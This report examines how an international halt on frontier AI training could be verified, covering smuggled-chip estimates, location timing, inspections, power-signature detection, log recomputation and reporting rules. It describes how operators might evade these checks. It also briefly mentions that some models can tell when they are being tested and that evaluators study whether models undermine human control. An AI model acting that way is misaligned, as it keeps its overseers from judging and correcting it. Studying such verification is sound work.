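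Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, more than a third of the total. They may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate allows for the possibility that none of them did.

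The worldwide gap is much larger. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but 4–8 million of them weren't yet running. Inspectors would have to find those chips in warehouses before they could learn much from a remainder of 1 or 2%.

### Locating chips by signal timing

A trusted server can send a chip a random number and time its reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, which shows which chip sent it. Since no signal travels faster than light,

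distance ≤ c × (t − p) / 2

where t is the total time, p is the time the chip needs to prepare its reply, and c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond.

For example, if a chip in southern Malaysia answers a server in Singapore in 2 milliseconds, after subtracting p, it must be within 300 km of the server. If someone moved the chip to Shenzhen, China, about 2,600 km away, its reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. The owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem closer.

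*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to narrow down a chip's location by combining measurements from several servers. The result is usually accurate only to the country level, though it can be much more precise if a server is nearby, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

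Avellar and Grunewald think that within about a year exporters could start using signal timing to locate chips, because existing chips can prove their identity. But this method reveals little about chips in transit or in storage. Inspectors would have to follow up when a chip doesn't respond, because it might be broken, switched off or running in a secret data centre.

The greatest weakness is the secret key, which someone with the right laboratory equipment might extract from the chip. They could then leave a decoy to answer the server and move the real chip elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes an attempt to identify chips by small manufacturing differences instead. In the test, different parts of a chip race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed is the chip's fingerprint. Each challenge sets different delays,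 so an owner can't reuse an old answer.

In a fingerprinting test of 24 NVIDIA H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time. But a register would have to distinguish millions of chips, and the test did not establish whether fingerprints survive years of use or changes in temperature.

An owner could also hide a chip's move by speeding up the calculation. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so making it 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so allowing for the round trip, this could hide a move of nearly 3,000 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that the method is secure only if nobody can speed up the calculation or simulate the chip.

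### Inspections and seals

Physical inspections don't need new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could also put seals on racks and doors, which would show whether anyone had opened them between visits.

Inspectors don't have to check every server. If a fraction f of the servers are fake or missing, and inspectors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

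1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the servers are fake, inspectors who check 60 have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If 1% are fake, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. This works only if inspectors choose the servers themselves and can recognise a fake.

The world's AI chips may be difficult to count and locate. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set up non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial numbers, in place of servers already sent to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check everyone's credentials and test whether the equipment works.

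An exporter could also ask an owner to return a randomly chosen chip at short notice, which would be hard for anyone who had sold it. Video inspections would cost less than visits, but an owner could stage them or use AI to fake the footage.

Visits take a lot of staff time, and BIS is already short of money. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully close the gap. Money would be less of a problem under a serious treaty. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that Plan A's verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. The initial cost seems small beside the hundreds of billions companies spend on data centres each year. Inspectors would still need permission to enter, which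 could be much harder to get than funding.

### Satellite images and electricity records

Large data centres are difficult to hide from satellites because they take months to build and need substations and rows of cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so a thermal image can help show whether a site is running, but not how many chips are inside or which model they are.

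Small sites are harder to detect. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 300,000 of them need about 420 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A cluster of 1,000 needs only 1.4 megawatts and would fit inside an ordinary industrial building, but it could still reach Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

Public information alone misses even some very large systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) presents a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, each of which, when it started running, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading one. The dataset captures an estimated 10–20% of the total. Intelligence agencies would presumably find more because they have better images and other sources.

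Electricity companies already measure how much power large customers use, and they often hear about a new site years before it opens. Their records would show a large, steady load but not its purpose. An owner could put chips in a steelworks that already uses a lot of power, or generate electricity on site, as some secret bitcoin miners in China have done.

The next table compares the methods. The entries for seals, satellites and electricity are rough judgements because there don't seem to be good published tests of how well these methods would find hidden AI chips.

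| Method | What it detects | Accuracy | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal timing | Approximate location of a chip that answers | Usually the country | Under $1 million for the servers | Possible within about a year |
| Inspection | Chips present and working | High with random checks and working tests | High, mostly staff | Ready where inspectors have access |
| Seals and cameras | Chips removed between visits | High if tampering leaves signs | Moderate | Ready where inspectors have access |
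| Satellite and thermal images | Construction, cooling and large running sites | Good for large sites, poor for small ones | Low per site, high for a global search | Already in use |
| Electricity records | Large power loads | Precise about power, vague about its use | Low if utilities share data | Meters exist, but foreign access is rare |

Combining several methods would work better than relying on any one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest monitoring chips continuously with signal timing, checking them periodically by video, and visiting when something looks wrong.

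### Location rules in the United States

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Avellar and Grunewald report that a House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, when it still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. The bill covers only American exports, so a treaty would need equivalent rules for chips designed in China and for those that never leave the United States.

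NVIDIA said in December 2025 that it was building software that owners could choose to install to monitor their chips, including the chips' locations. This could help an honest cloud company notice missing chips, but a smuggler would not install it.

### How many chips could stay hidden?

In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in huge data centres that would be hard to hide and investigators could trace most of the rest through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. Under the plan, both countries would also put auditors in the chip factories, so new chips would go only to licensed sites.

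The remaining 1.5% is near the pessimistic end of the group's range. The group estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence. This assumes the United States carries out its side of the plan well.

Estimates of past smuggling are somewhat higher. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock. Known allegations account for nearly 300,000.

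Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. The first starts with chips that allegedly left legal supply chains, adjusts for undetected cases, and gives a total of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by how much each sells, and gives about 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on the assumption that journalists and officials detect about a quarter of smuggling, which Epoch AI bases partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

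An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, estimated 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This is similar to Epoch AI's figure but supports it only modestly, because both estimates draw on the same earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. China's legal chips are also hard to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the country's total compute an unanswered question.

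These estimates don't directly contradict the 98.5% figure. American officials have lost track of the smuggled chips, but the Chinese government may know where they are or could find out. If China joined a halt and wanted it to work, it could declare most of them. The smuggling figures are therefore a better guide to how many chips China could leave off the register if it cheated than to how many would stay missing if both governments cooperated.

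### What hidden chips could train

At the training speed assumed earlier, each H100 can contribute about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP a year.

| Hidden compute | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder in the register example | 20,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 35 hours |
| 1.5% of chips sold by the end of 2025 | 300,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 hours |
| Epoch AI's central smuggling estimate | 660,000 | 8.3 × 10²⁷ | 1 hour |
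| Upper end of Epoch AI's range | 1.6 million | 2.0 × 10²⁸ | 26 minutes |
| 1.5% of Plan A's stock at the start of 2029 | 3 million | 3.8 × 10²⁸ | 14 minutes |

These are upper limits, because they assume that one developer has all the chips and can use them together. Smugglers have sold chips to many buyers, some of whom ordered only 200 or 300 at a time. But a secret project that gathered just 5% of Epoch AI's central estimate would have 33,000 H100-equivalents. In a year, it could do a training run about 100 times the size of DeepSeek-R1's.

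Whether that is dangerous depends on the terms of the halt. Under Plan A, permitted projects would have far more compute, and the AI Futures Project thinks a secret project with the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same chips would be far more than a secret project needed to exceed it. A register that covers 98.5% of chips could probably stop a secret project from matching the old frontier for long, but it couldn't enforce such a low cap on its own.

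### Signs that someone is preparing to restart

A developer that needed more hardware would probably give some warning, perhaps by ordering unusual amounts of memory or networking equipment. The Institute for Progress notes in *The H20 Problem* that Huawei stockpiled a year's worth of high-bandwidth memory after news of planned export controls leaked. A company might do the same if it expected a halt to end or planned to break it, but also if it expected a shortage or higher prices.

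Grid connection requests and new construction can give a year or more of warning for a very large site. But companies have good reason to build while inference is growing this fast, so a new data centre wouldn't be suspicious by itself.

Moving chips between sites is harder to explain, especially if a company gathers them in one place, because pretraining needs one large cluster and inference usually doesn't. Orders for very fast connections between buildings would deserve more attention than orders for chips alone. But a company might move chips for cheaper power or easier maintenance, and some large models also need many linked chips for inference.

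Innocent growth could cause many false alarms. Suppose 200 sites are expanding for ordinary reasons and one more is preparing a secret restart. If a warning sign appears at 80% of sites preparing to restart and 10% of innocent ones, inspectors would expect about 20 false alarms, and a site with the sign would have only about a 4% chance of preparing a restart. If a second, independent sign appeared at the same rates, a site with both would have about a 24% chance. But the signs usually aren't independent, because a company expanding its inference service will order chips, request power and start building at around the same time.

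Inspectors could reduce false alarms by asking companies to declare expansions in advance, then looking for work that didn't match those declarations. But a developer with enough declared chips could restart training without ordering or moving anything, so inspectors would also have to check what those chips were computing.

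## Can inspectors tell training from permitted computing?

Most proposed halts allow inference, so declared data centres would stay full of working chips that a developer could switch to training just by changing the software.

Inspectors could rule out training by having the power cut, but that would also stop inference. They could also read the code that the chips run, which Scher and Thiergart point out needs no new technology. But a government might guard that code as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and would develop tamper-resistant monitoring later. Other methods are meant to reveal what the chips are doing without exposing the code.

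### How training and inference differ

Training and inference consist mostly of the same arithmetic, so inspectors can't tell from a single operation which one a chip is running. The two differ in how the work is organised across the chips.

In each training step, the chips calculate gradients, the numbers that show how to change each weight. A large run splits each batch of data among thousands of chips, which must combine their gradients at every step. For inference, a group of about ten to a few hundred chips can serve a model, and separate groups hardly need to communicate.

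Training also needs more memory per weight than inference, because the chips must store gradients and other values used to update the weights. During inference, memory mainly holds the weights and a running record of each user's text.

The chips in a large training run alternate in sync between computing and exchanging gradients, so their power use rises and falls in a regular cycle, often about once a second. It drops by around 30% during each exchange. Power use also varies during inference, but usually without a steady rhythm, because requests arrive irregularly.

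The next table compares five ways to use these differences. Most of the times come from Scher and Thiergart's late-2024 estimates, which presumably assume that someone funds the work.

| Method | What inspectors learn | What stays confidential | What both sides must trust | Time to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on connections | Which chips can exchange data quickly | Code, weights and data | Cameras and networking equipment | Under 2 years |
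| Network taps | Whether declared traffic matches real traffic | Content of the traffic | Physical security of the site | Months for a demonstration, unknown for full use |
| Power measurements | Whether the chips seem to be training | Code and data, though fine measurements can leak details of a model | The meter and any reference recordings | Under 2 years with reference recordings |
| Logs with recomputation | Whether sampled work happened as declared | Everything except the result of the check | The facility that repeats the work | 1–5 years |
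| Secure hardware | Whatever the hardware can report | Everything else | The hardware's design, manufacture and casing | 2–5 years |

### Limiting the connections between chips

Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of about 128 chips. Chips within a group could exchange data at full speed, but the links between groups would be very slow. Inspectors would check the cables and switches and leave cameras to watch them.

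Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Its gradients take up about 810 gigabytes, and the chips combined them every 6.2 seconds. Each group of 128 chips therefore had to send and receive about

810 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB per second

The same group would need only about 85 kilobytes per second to receive text for inference, roughly 1.5 million times less.

Newer training methods narrow this gap by exchanging updates less often and compressing them. Scher and Thiergart assume that each change could cut the required bandwidth by a factor of 100, which together would bring it to about 13 megabytes per second. Their suggested limit of 125 kilobytes per second would still make such a run about 100 times slower. Developers can also reduce the data exchanged by giving each group different layers of the model. Even with a further 100-fold improvement, such a run would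 be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

These figures are illustrative and based on one model, and Scher and Thiergart stress that setting a real limit would require advice from AI developers. Such a limit would hinder some permitted work. Serving images or video needs faster links than serving text, and loading the Llama model into a group would take 75 days. The operator would need brief periods of fast connection, perhaps every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to watch those periods closely and make sure that the groups had no other way to communicate.

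A slow link doesn't prevent training within a group. At the speeds assumed earlier, 128 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about 54 hours and 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. Connection limits could therefore stop a frontier run but wouldn't fully enforce the low caps that Scher and colleagues want.

These limits are also easy to reverse. An operator could restore fast links soon after an agreed restart, but a government that abandoned the halt could do so just as quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building a similar limit into new chips, which would be harder to undo but would not cover chips already in use.

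### Recording what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. A device computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the content. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the data.

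Inspectors can later choose some hashes and ask for the matching data. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and that the declared work would have produced it. The inspectors learn the result without reading the data.

Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. Passive splitters in the optical cables let the operator see exactly what goes to the inspectors and check that no secrets leave with the hashes. The device also rewrites the parts of each message that could carry hidden information and evens out the timing of the messages.

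Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. They describe a design but don't report testing it. Taps at the edge of a site don't directly prevent secret training inside it. They make it harder to get the results out, so the operator might still have a trained model that it couldn't easily move.

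Taps between the chips would reveal more, because inspectors could compare the internal traffic with the declared work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that such taps could work with existing chips, but that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips. Nobody has fully worked out how to confirm from this traffic that the chips ran only the declared work.

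### Measuring power

AI chips already report readings such as power use and temperature. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these readings to identify training with about 98% accuracy, without slowing the chips. But the operator's software collects the readings, so a dishonest operator could falsify them.

An inspector could measure the current with a separate probe instead. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. They recorded the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, then trained a program to distinguish training, inference and other computing. The program was right 97% of the time on language models it hadn't been trained on.

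They also tried four ways to disguise training, which reduced its speed by 28–69%. They tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from examples of the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, a disguised form of fine-tuning, 48–88% of the time, and adding a check for the moment when the weights change raised this to at least 98%. All the recordings came from one chip, so other hardware could give different results.

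*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the chip's supply current while it does its permitted work, then looks for anything that differs from the recording. In tests on one H200, the method detected all 188 bursts of training hidden within declared inference, half of them within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

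If that rate held for every chip, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. But the rate is based on a single alarm, too few for a good estimate, and inspectors could look for alarms on many chips at once, since a frontier run needs thousands. The method also depends heavily on the reference recording. The monitor may raise constant alarms if the recording leaves out some permitted work. If forbidden training is included, the monitor may later miss such training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would need to control the recording closely and get a new one whenever the operator changed its software substantially.

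A meter on the whole building would be less intrusive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre and searched its power readings for the regular cycle of a large training run. The cycle often drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so their program tracks it. With at least two readings a second, the program detected 96% or more of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, and gave false alarms 1% of the time.

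They then tested eight ways to hide the cycle, most of which barely worked. The most effective method hid training in 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, however, the program still detected 87% of the runs, with a false alarm about once in a thousand days. In a small training experiment, this method required 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after tuning.

The reliance on simulation is a serious limitation, because real facility data is mostly secret and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements to check their model of inference. They searched for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but Llama's training steps took 6.2 seconds, so a real detector would probably need a wider range. Some legitimate work could also cause false alarms. For example, a company that processes documents in large batches may use power in a regular cycle.

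### Checking logs by recomputing a sample

An operator could keep a signed log of what its chips do. For training, the log would include the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. A facility that both sides trust would pick part of the run, repeat the training from one saved copy and check whether the result matches the next. For inference, the facility would run the same model on the same request and compare the answers.

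The answers may not match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change the result. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this order often depends on how many requests a server is handling, and says inspectors will probably need statistical checks when companies use different hardware and software. Allowing small differences could leave room for undeclared work. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that exact matches are possible if the operator records enough about its setup. Cankaya achieved them by simulating one NVIDIA GPU's rounding on another, without requiring settings that slow inference.

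Suppose a data centre has 12,800 H100s in 100 groups of 128, and logs one record per group per hour. That makes 72,000 records in 30 days. Each group performs about 1.84 × 10²⁰ operations an hour, so hiding a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 5,400 false records. If inspectors recompute a random share q of the records, and m records are false, the reasoning used earlier for server inspections gives their chance of catching at least one as about

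1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

| Share of records checked | One false record | 54 false records (10²² FLOP) | 5,400 false records (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 42% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 94% | Almost 100% |

Checking 1% of the records would keep one group of 128 chips busy all month, which seems a modest amount of computing. These checks would almost certainly detect a run at the cap, but would probably miss a run of 10²² FLOP.

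The example assumes that recomputation always reveals a false record. If it did so only half the time, the 94% in the bottom row would fall to about 75%. The whole site could also finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 54 hours, so inspectors who waited until the end of the month could be almost certain of detecting the run, but the model would already exist by then.

Inspectors must also do compute accounting, which means comparing the work verified in the log with the site's total capacity to see whether enough is left over for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP in theory might use 1.5 × 10²⁵. If inspectors can't tell how much repetition was necessary, some of the computing reported as repetition could be other work.

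### Secure hardware

Chips could also monitor which programs they run. Some already have features that protect code and data from outsiders, and a stronger version of these features could report whether a chip was running an approved program. An international body might approve specific programs, such as one that runs a named model, and the chip would block all others.

The main difficulty is trust in the manufacturer. The United States might suspect that a checking device made in China contains a hidden flaw, and China would have the same worry about American chips. A survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues concludes that no single technique can give enough assurance against a very capable attacker. Inspectors also can't easily repair a flaw built into a chip.

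Scher and Thiergart therefore see more short-term promise in a separate secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. This could perhaps be ready in about two years and fitted to existing chips, whereas building the same protection into new AI chips might take three to five. If it worked well, inspectors could trust a chip's reports without knowing where the chip was.

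The processor would still need a rule for recognising training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests the processor could automatically measure power, memory use and communication, but warns that this method might flag permitted work or miss forbidden work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described this kind of hardware as still at an early design stage.

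Another option is to make chips that are good at inference and very bad at training. Some companies already sell inference chips, but owners could probably adapt some of them for training. Scher and Thiergart therefore estimate that suitable chips are one to four years away.

### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

Since a good part of an RL run is inference, an inspector who examined one chip at random could easily find nothing else.

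The weight updates still leave signs. Each one changes the weights in the same way that Gargiulo and Kulp could detect, and the new weights have to reach the chips that produce the attempts. Slow connections between groups of chips would make that transfer difficult for a large model. Logs could also show whether the answers went to customers or back into training. But companies also use models internally for research and software development, so answers that stay inside a site aren't proof of RL.

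The terms of the halt also have to define which operations count toward a compute cap. Suppose four fifths of an RL run's operations produce attempts and one fifth update the weights. If inspectors counted only the updates, the run could use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total before reaching a cap of 10²⁴. If they counted the attempts too, they would have to distinguish them from ordinary inference, which is much harder.

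This problem may grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, because models are gaining more from long reasoning at inference time and lighter forms of training are becoming more powerful. Even a perfect test for training wouldn't reveal how much a company had improved an existing model by letting it reason for longer.

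### Permitted small runs

Inspectors would have to measure the size of each run under a cap that allows small runs and fine-tuning, but not under a ban on all new training. Kimpson and colleagues' detector can find a large run among several smaller ones, but it would also detect permitted runs, and a run's power cycle alone doesn't show its size.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) found that total energy use only weakly limits how much computing a dishonest operator could have done, even though more operations usually need more electricity. Inspectors would probably need logs to add up the permitted runs, including small runs that together continue training one model.

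### Training spread over several sites

Training divided among several sites has worked in tests with small models. In experiments that Scher and Thiergart review, groups of chips training a model with 150 million weights exchanged updates 500 times less often with little loss of performance. A model with 1.1 billion weights did noticeably worse at that setting but fairly well with 125 steps between exchanges. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, so these results may not carry over.

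Exempting small sites is still risky because a training run could be divided among them. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor sites with only hundreds or a few thousand chips, which would greatly increase the number of inspections. Limiting the data that enters and leaves each site would help, because the parts of a divided run still have to exchange updates. Power readings would be less reliable, since Kimpson and colleagues tested their detector only on runs whose chips all work in step. Undeclared sites would escape all of these checks.

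### How soon could this work?

Optimists think engineers can solve most of these problems fairly quickly. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander says the technology for monitoring declared data centres would take one to two years to get ready, and that he has recommended grants to groups building it. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found plausible ways to address every difficulty they identified. They also want several independent methods, including reports from staff, so that a cheater would have to defeat them all.

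Sceptics argue that an inspector would face a government with plenty of money and skilled engineers. Baker and colleagues themselves expect that people could get around the technical methods until research has advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that simple measurements such as power use would stop a determined state, because disguising the training might slow it by only about 20%.

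The power tests of 2026 suggest that disguising training takes more resources than that and often fails, which supports the optimists. But the measurements came from single chips, the data-centre results came from a simulation, and none of the studies tested methods against a government that had spent years preparing to cheat. A basic system that detects large, ordinary training runs at declared sites seems possible in one to two years. That seems too short for a system that can also measure RL, add up small runs and withstand a state's best efforts to evade it.

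If governments agreed to a halt before the equipment was ready, they would have to use other methods. They could give inspectors closer access by letting them read the code, or they could slow the connections between chips, which would make some permitted services worse.

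## What could reporting rules, inspectors and staff reveal?

Inspectors can check declared chips only if governments have agreed to let them in. Without such an agreement, outsiders depend on what developers and their staff report.

### What a developer would have to disclose today

If frontier training resumed tomorrow, the European Union would be the most likely to receive official notice. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that the model will pass it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Developers can know this before training ends because they allocate compute in advance, according to a recital in the Act reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

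Notice could therefore arrive before a run starts, but a developer might claim not to have known that the run would cross the threshold until it did. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in about three days. The notice would then be due about 17 days into the run, by which time the run could have used almost 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Act also has a large exemption for models used for research or development before they go on the EU market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A developer that kept a new model for its own research could argue that it owed no notice, and a secret restart would probably begin that way. The European Commission can designate an unreported model as having systemic risk, but only if it finds out about the model. It must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, though Article 52 doesn't require the list to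 include training start dates. The Commission is reviewing the 10²⁵ threshold, and raising it would exempt more runs.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They also send that office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Those summaries could reveal an unreleased model, but probably only after it has been trained.

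New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers. An auditor with access to training records could find an undeclared run, though usually after it had taken place.

In September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). They promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team and an outside evaluator check the controls, and report to a board committee, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and sets up no common auditor or testing method. A board committee might well hear about a new run, but it would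 have no duty to tell the government.

| Rule | What the developer discloses | To whom | When | Notice before a run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model above 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or knowing that it will | Possible |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each new model | Public | Model report by release | No |
| California SB 53 | Incidents, risks from internal use | State emergency office | 15 days for most incidents, usually three months for internal use | No |
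| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | State government | Within 72 hours | No |
| White House accord | Results of internal and outside checks | The company's own board | No fixed date | No |

None of these rules seems to require a developer to report the start of a training run. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would partly fill this gap by requiring approval for medium-sized runs. Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies assess risks before training an advanced model, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The law would give governments early notice only if companies had to file the assessment before training began.

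Companies can also meet a reporting duty without revealing much. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will write one document to satisfy the law and follow another.

A duty to report new runs would be useful even against a developer that planned to ignore it. At present, a company that starts a large run in secret may have broken no rule. If it had to register the run, any unregistered run that inspectors found would be a breach, whatever its stated purpose. Scher makes a similar argument for registering research plans, since a researcher who skipped registration could hardly claim to have broken the rules by accident.

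### Monitoring research

A register of large runs would miss the small experiments that improve AI methods. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 measures that could help enforce a ban on some of this work. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a well-known AI company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or other researchers with few resources.

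The table gives a selection. The intrusiveness ratings are rough judgements based on his descriptions.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Intrusiveness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Secret projects | Low | Somebody has to come forward |
| Compliance statements signed by several employees | Work that staff refuse to deny | Low | Ineffective against a skilled cheat |
| Registration of research plans | Projects close to the forbidden area | Moderate | Hard to predict where research will lead |
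| Code review by an AI | New training methods | Moderate | The company may hide code or trick the reviewer |
| Auditors who work at the company | Daily activity | High | Access to the right people and systems |
| Classifiers on what AI models read and write | AIs doing forbidden research | High | Disguised requests, unmonitored chips |
| Monitoring software on work devices | Undeclared research by staff | Very high | Staff may use other devices |
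| Search warrants | Notes, files and experiment records | Very high | Inspectors need a suspect and legal access |

Some of these measures have long precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site in a member country at short notice, and the host can't refuse. No country has ever used that right, though, so even a strong inspection power may do little if governments find it too provocative to use.

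Scher also suggests reviewing the code for large training runs for new methods. A secret group might discover a method on a few hidden chips, then want a large monitored cluster to make full use of it. An AI reviewer could compare the code with known methods and report only suspicious findings, which would protect most trade secrets. The review wouldn't stop the group from discovering the method, and it wouldn't help if the group also had a large secret cluster.

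Inspectors could also test models for unexplained improvement. If a halt froze both compute and research, capabilities should stay roughly level, so a sudden rise would suggest that someone had broken the rules. But nobody can reliably predict how a change in training will affect a model's abilities, and some models can tell when they are being tested. A surprising score would therefore justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a breach, and testing would miss any model that inspectors didn't know about.

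Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, because a project could use them both for experiments and to run AI researchers. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding such projects, and automated checks to work best at declared companies. These are informal judgements, and no one has tested the measures together. He is unsure how easy verification would be overall.

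He also warns that governments could abuse the more intrusive measures to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. That seems a strong reason to start with whistleblower channels and reviews that reveal nothing except possible breaches. Monitoring thousands of researchers' personal communications would be much harder to justify, especially if experiments on eight chips still remained practically undetectable.

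### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders already work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because details of compute and training are commercially sensitive, but it can show those details to evaluators, who then publish their conclusions.

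Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. It can remove some narrowly defined details, but METR can publicly object.

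With that access, the six would probably notice a large new training run. They could see thousands of chips assigned to it without knowing the model's design. But they have no duty to alert a foreign government.

OpenAI gives outsiders less access. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control. Transluce, a lab that studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks on OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

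METR will examine OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including saved copies of the model and records from the monitors. OpenAI's terms let METR set its own priorities within that run (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). That could give METR a detailed picture of the run, but it wouldn't help METR find another run that OpenAI hadn't mentioned.

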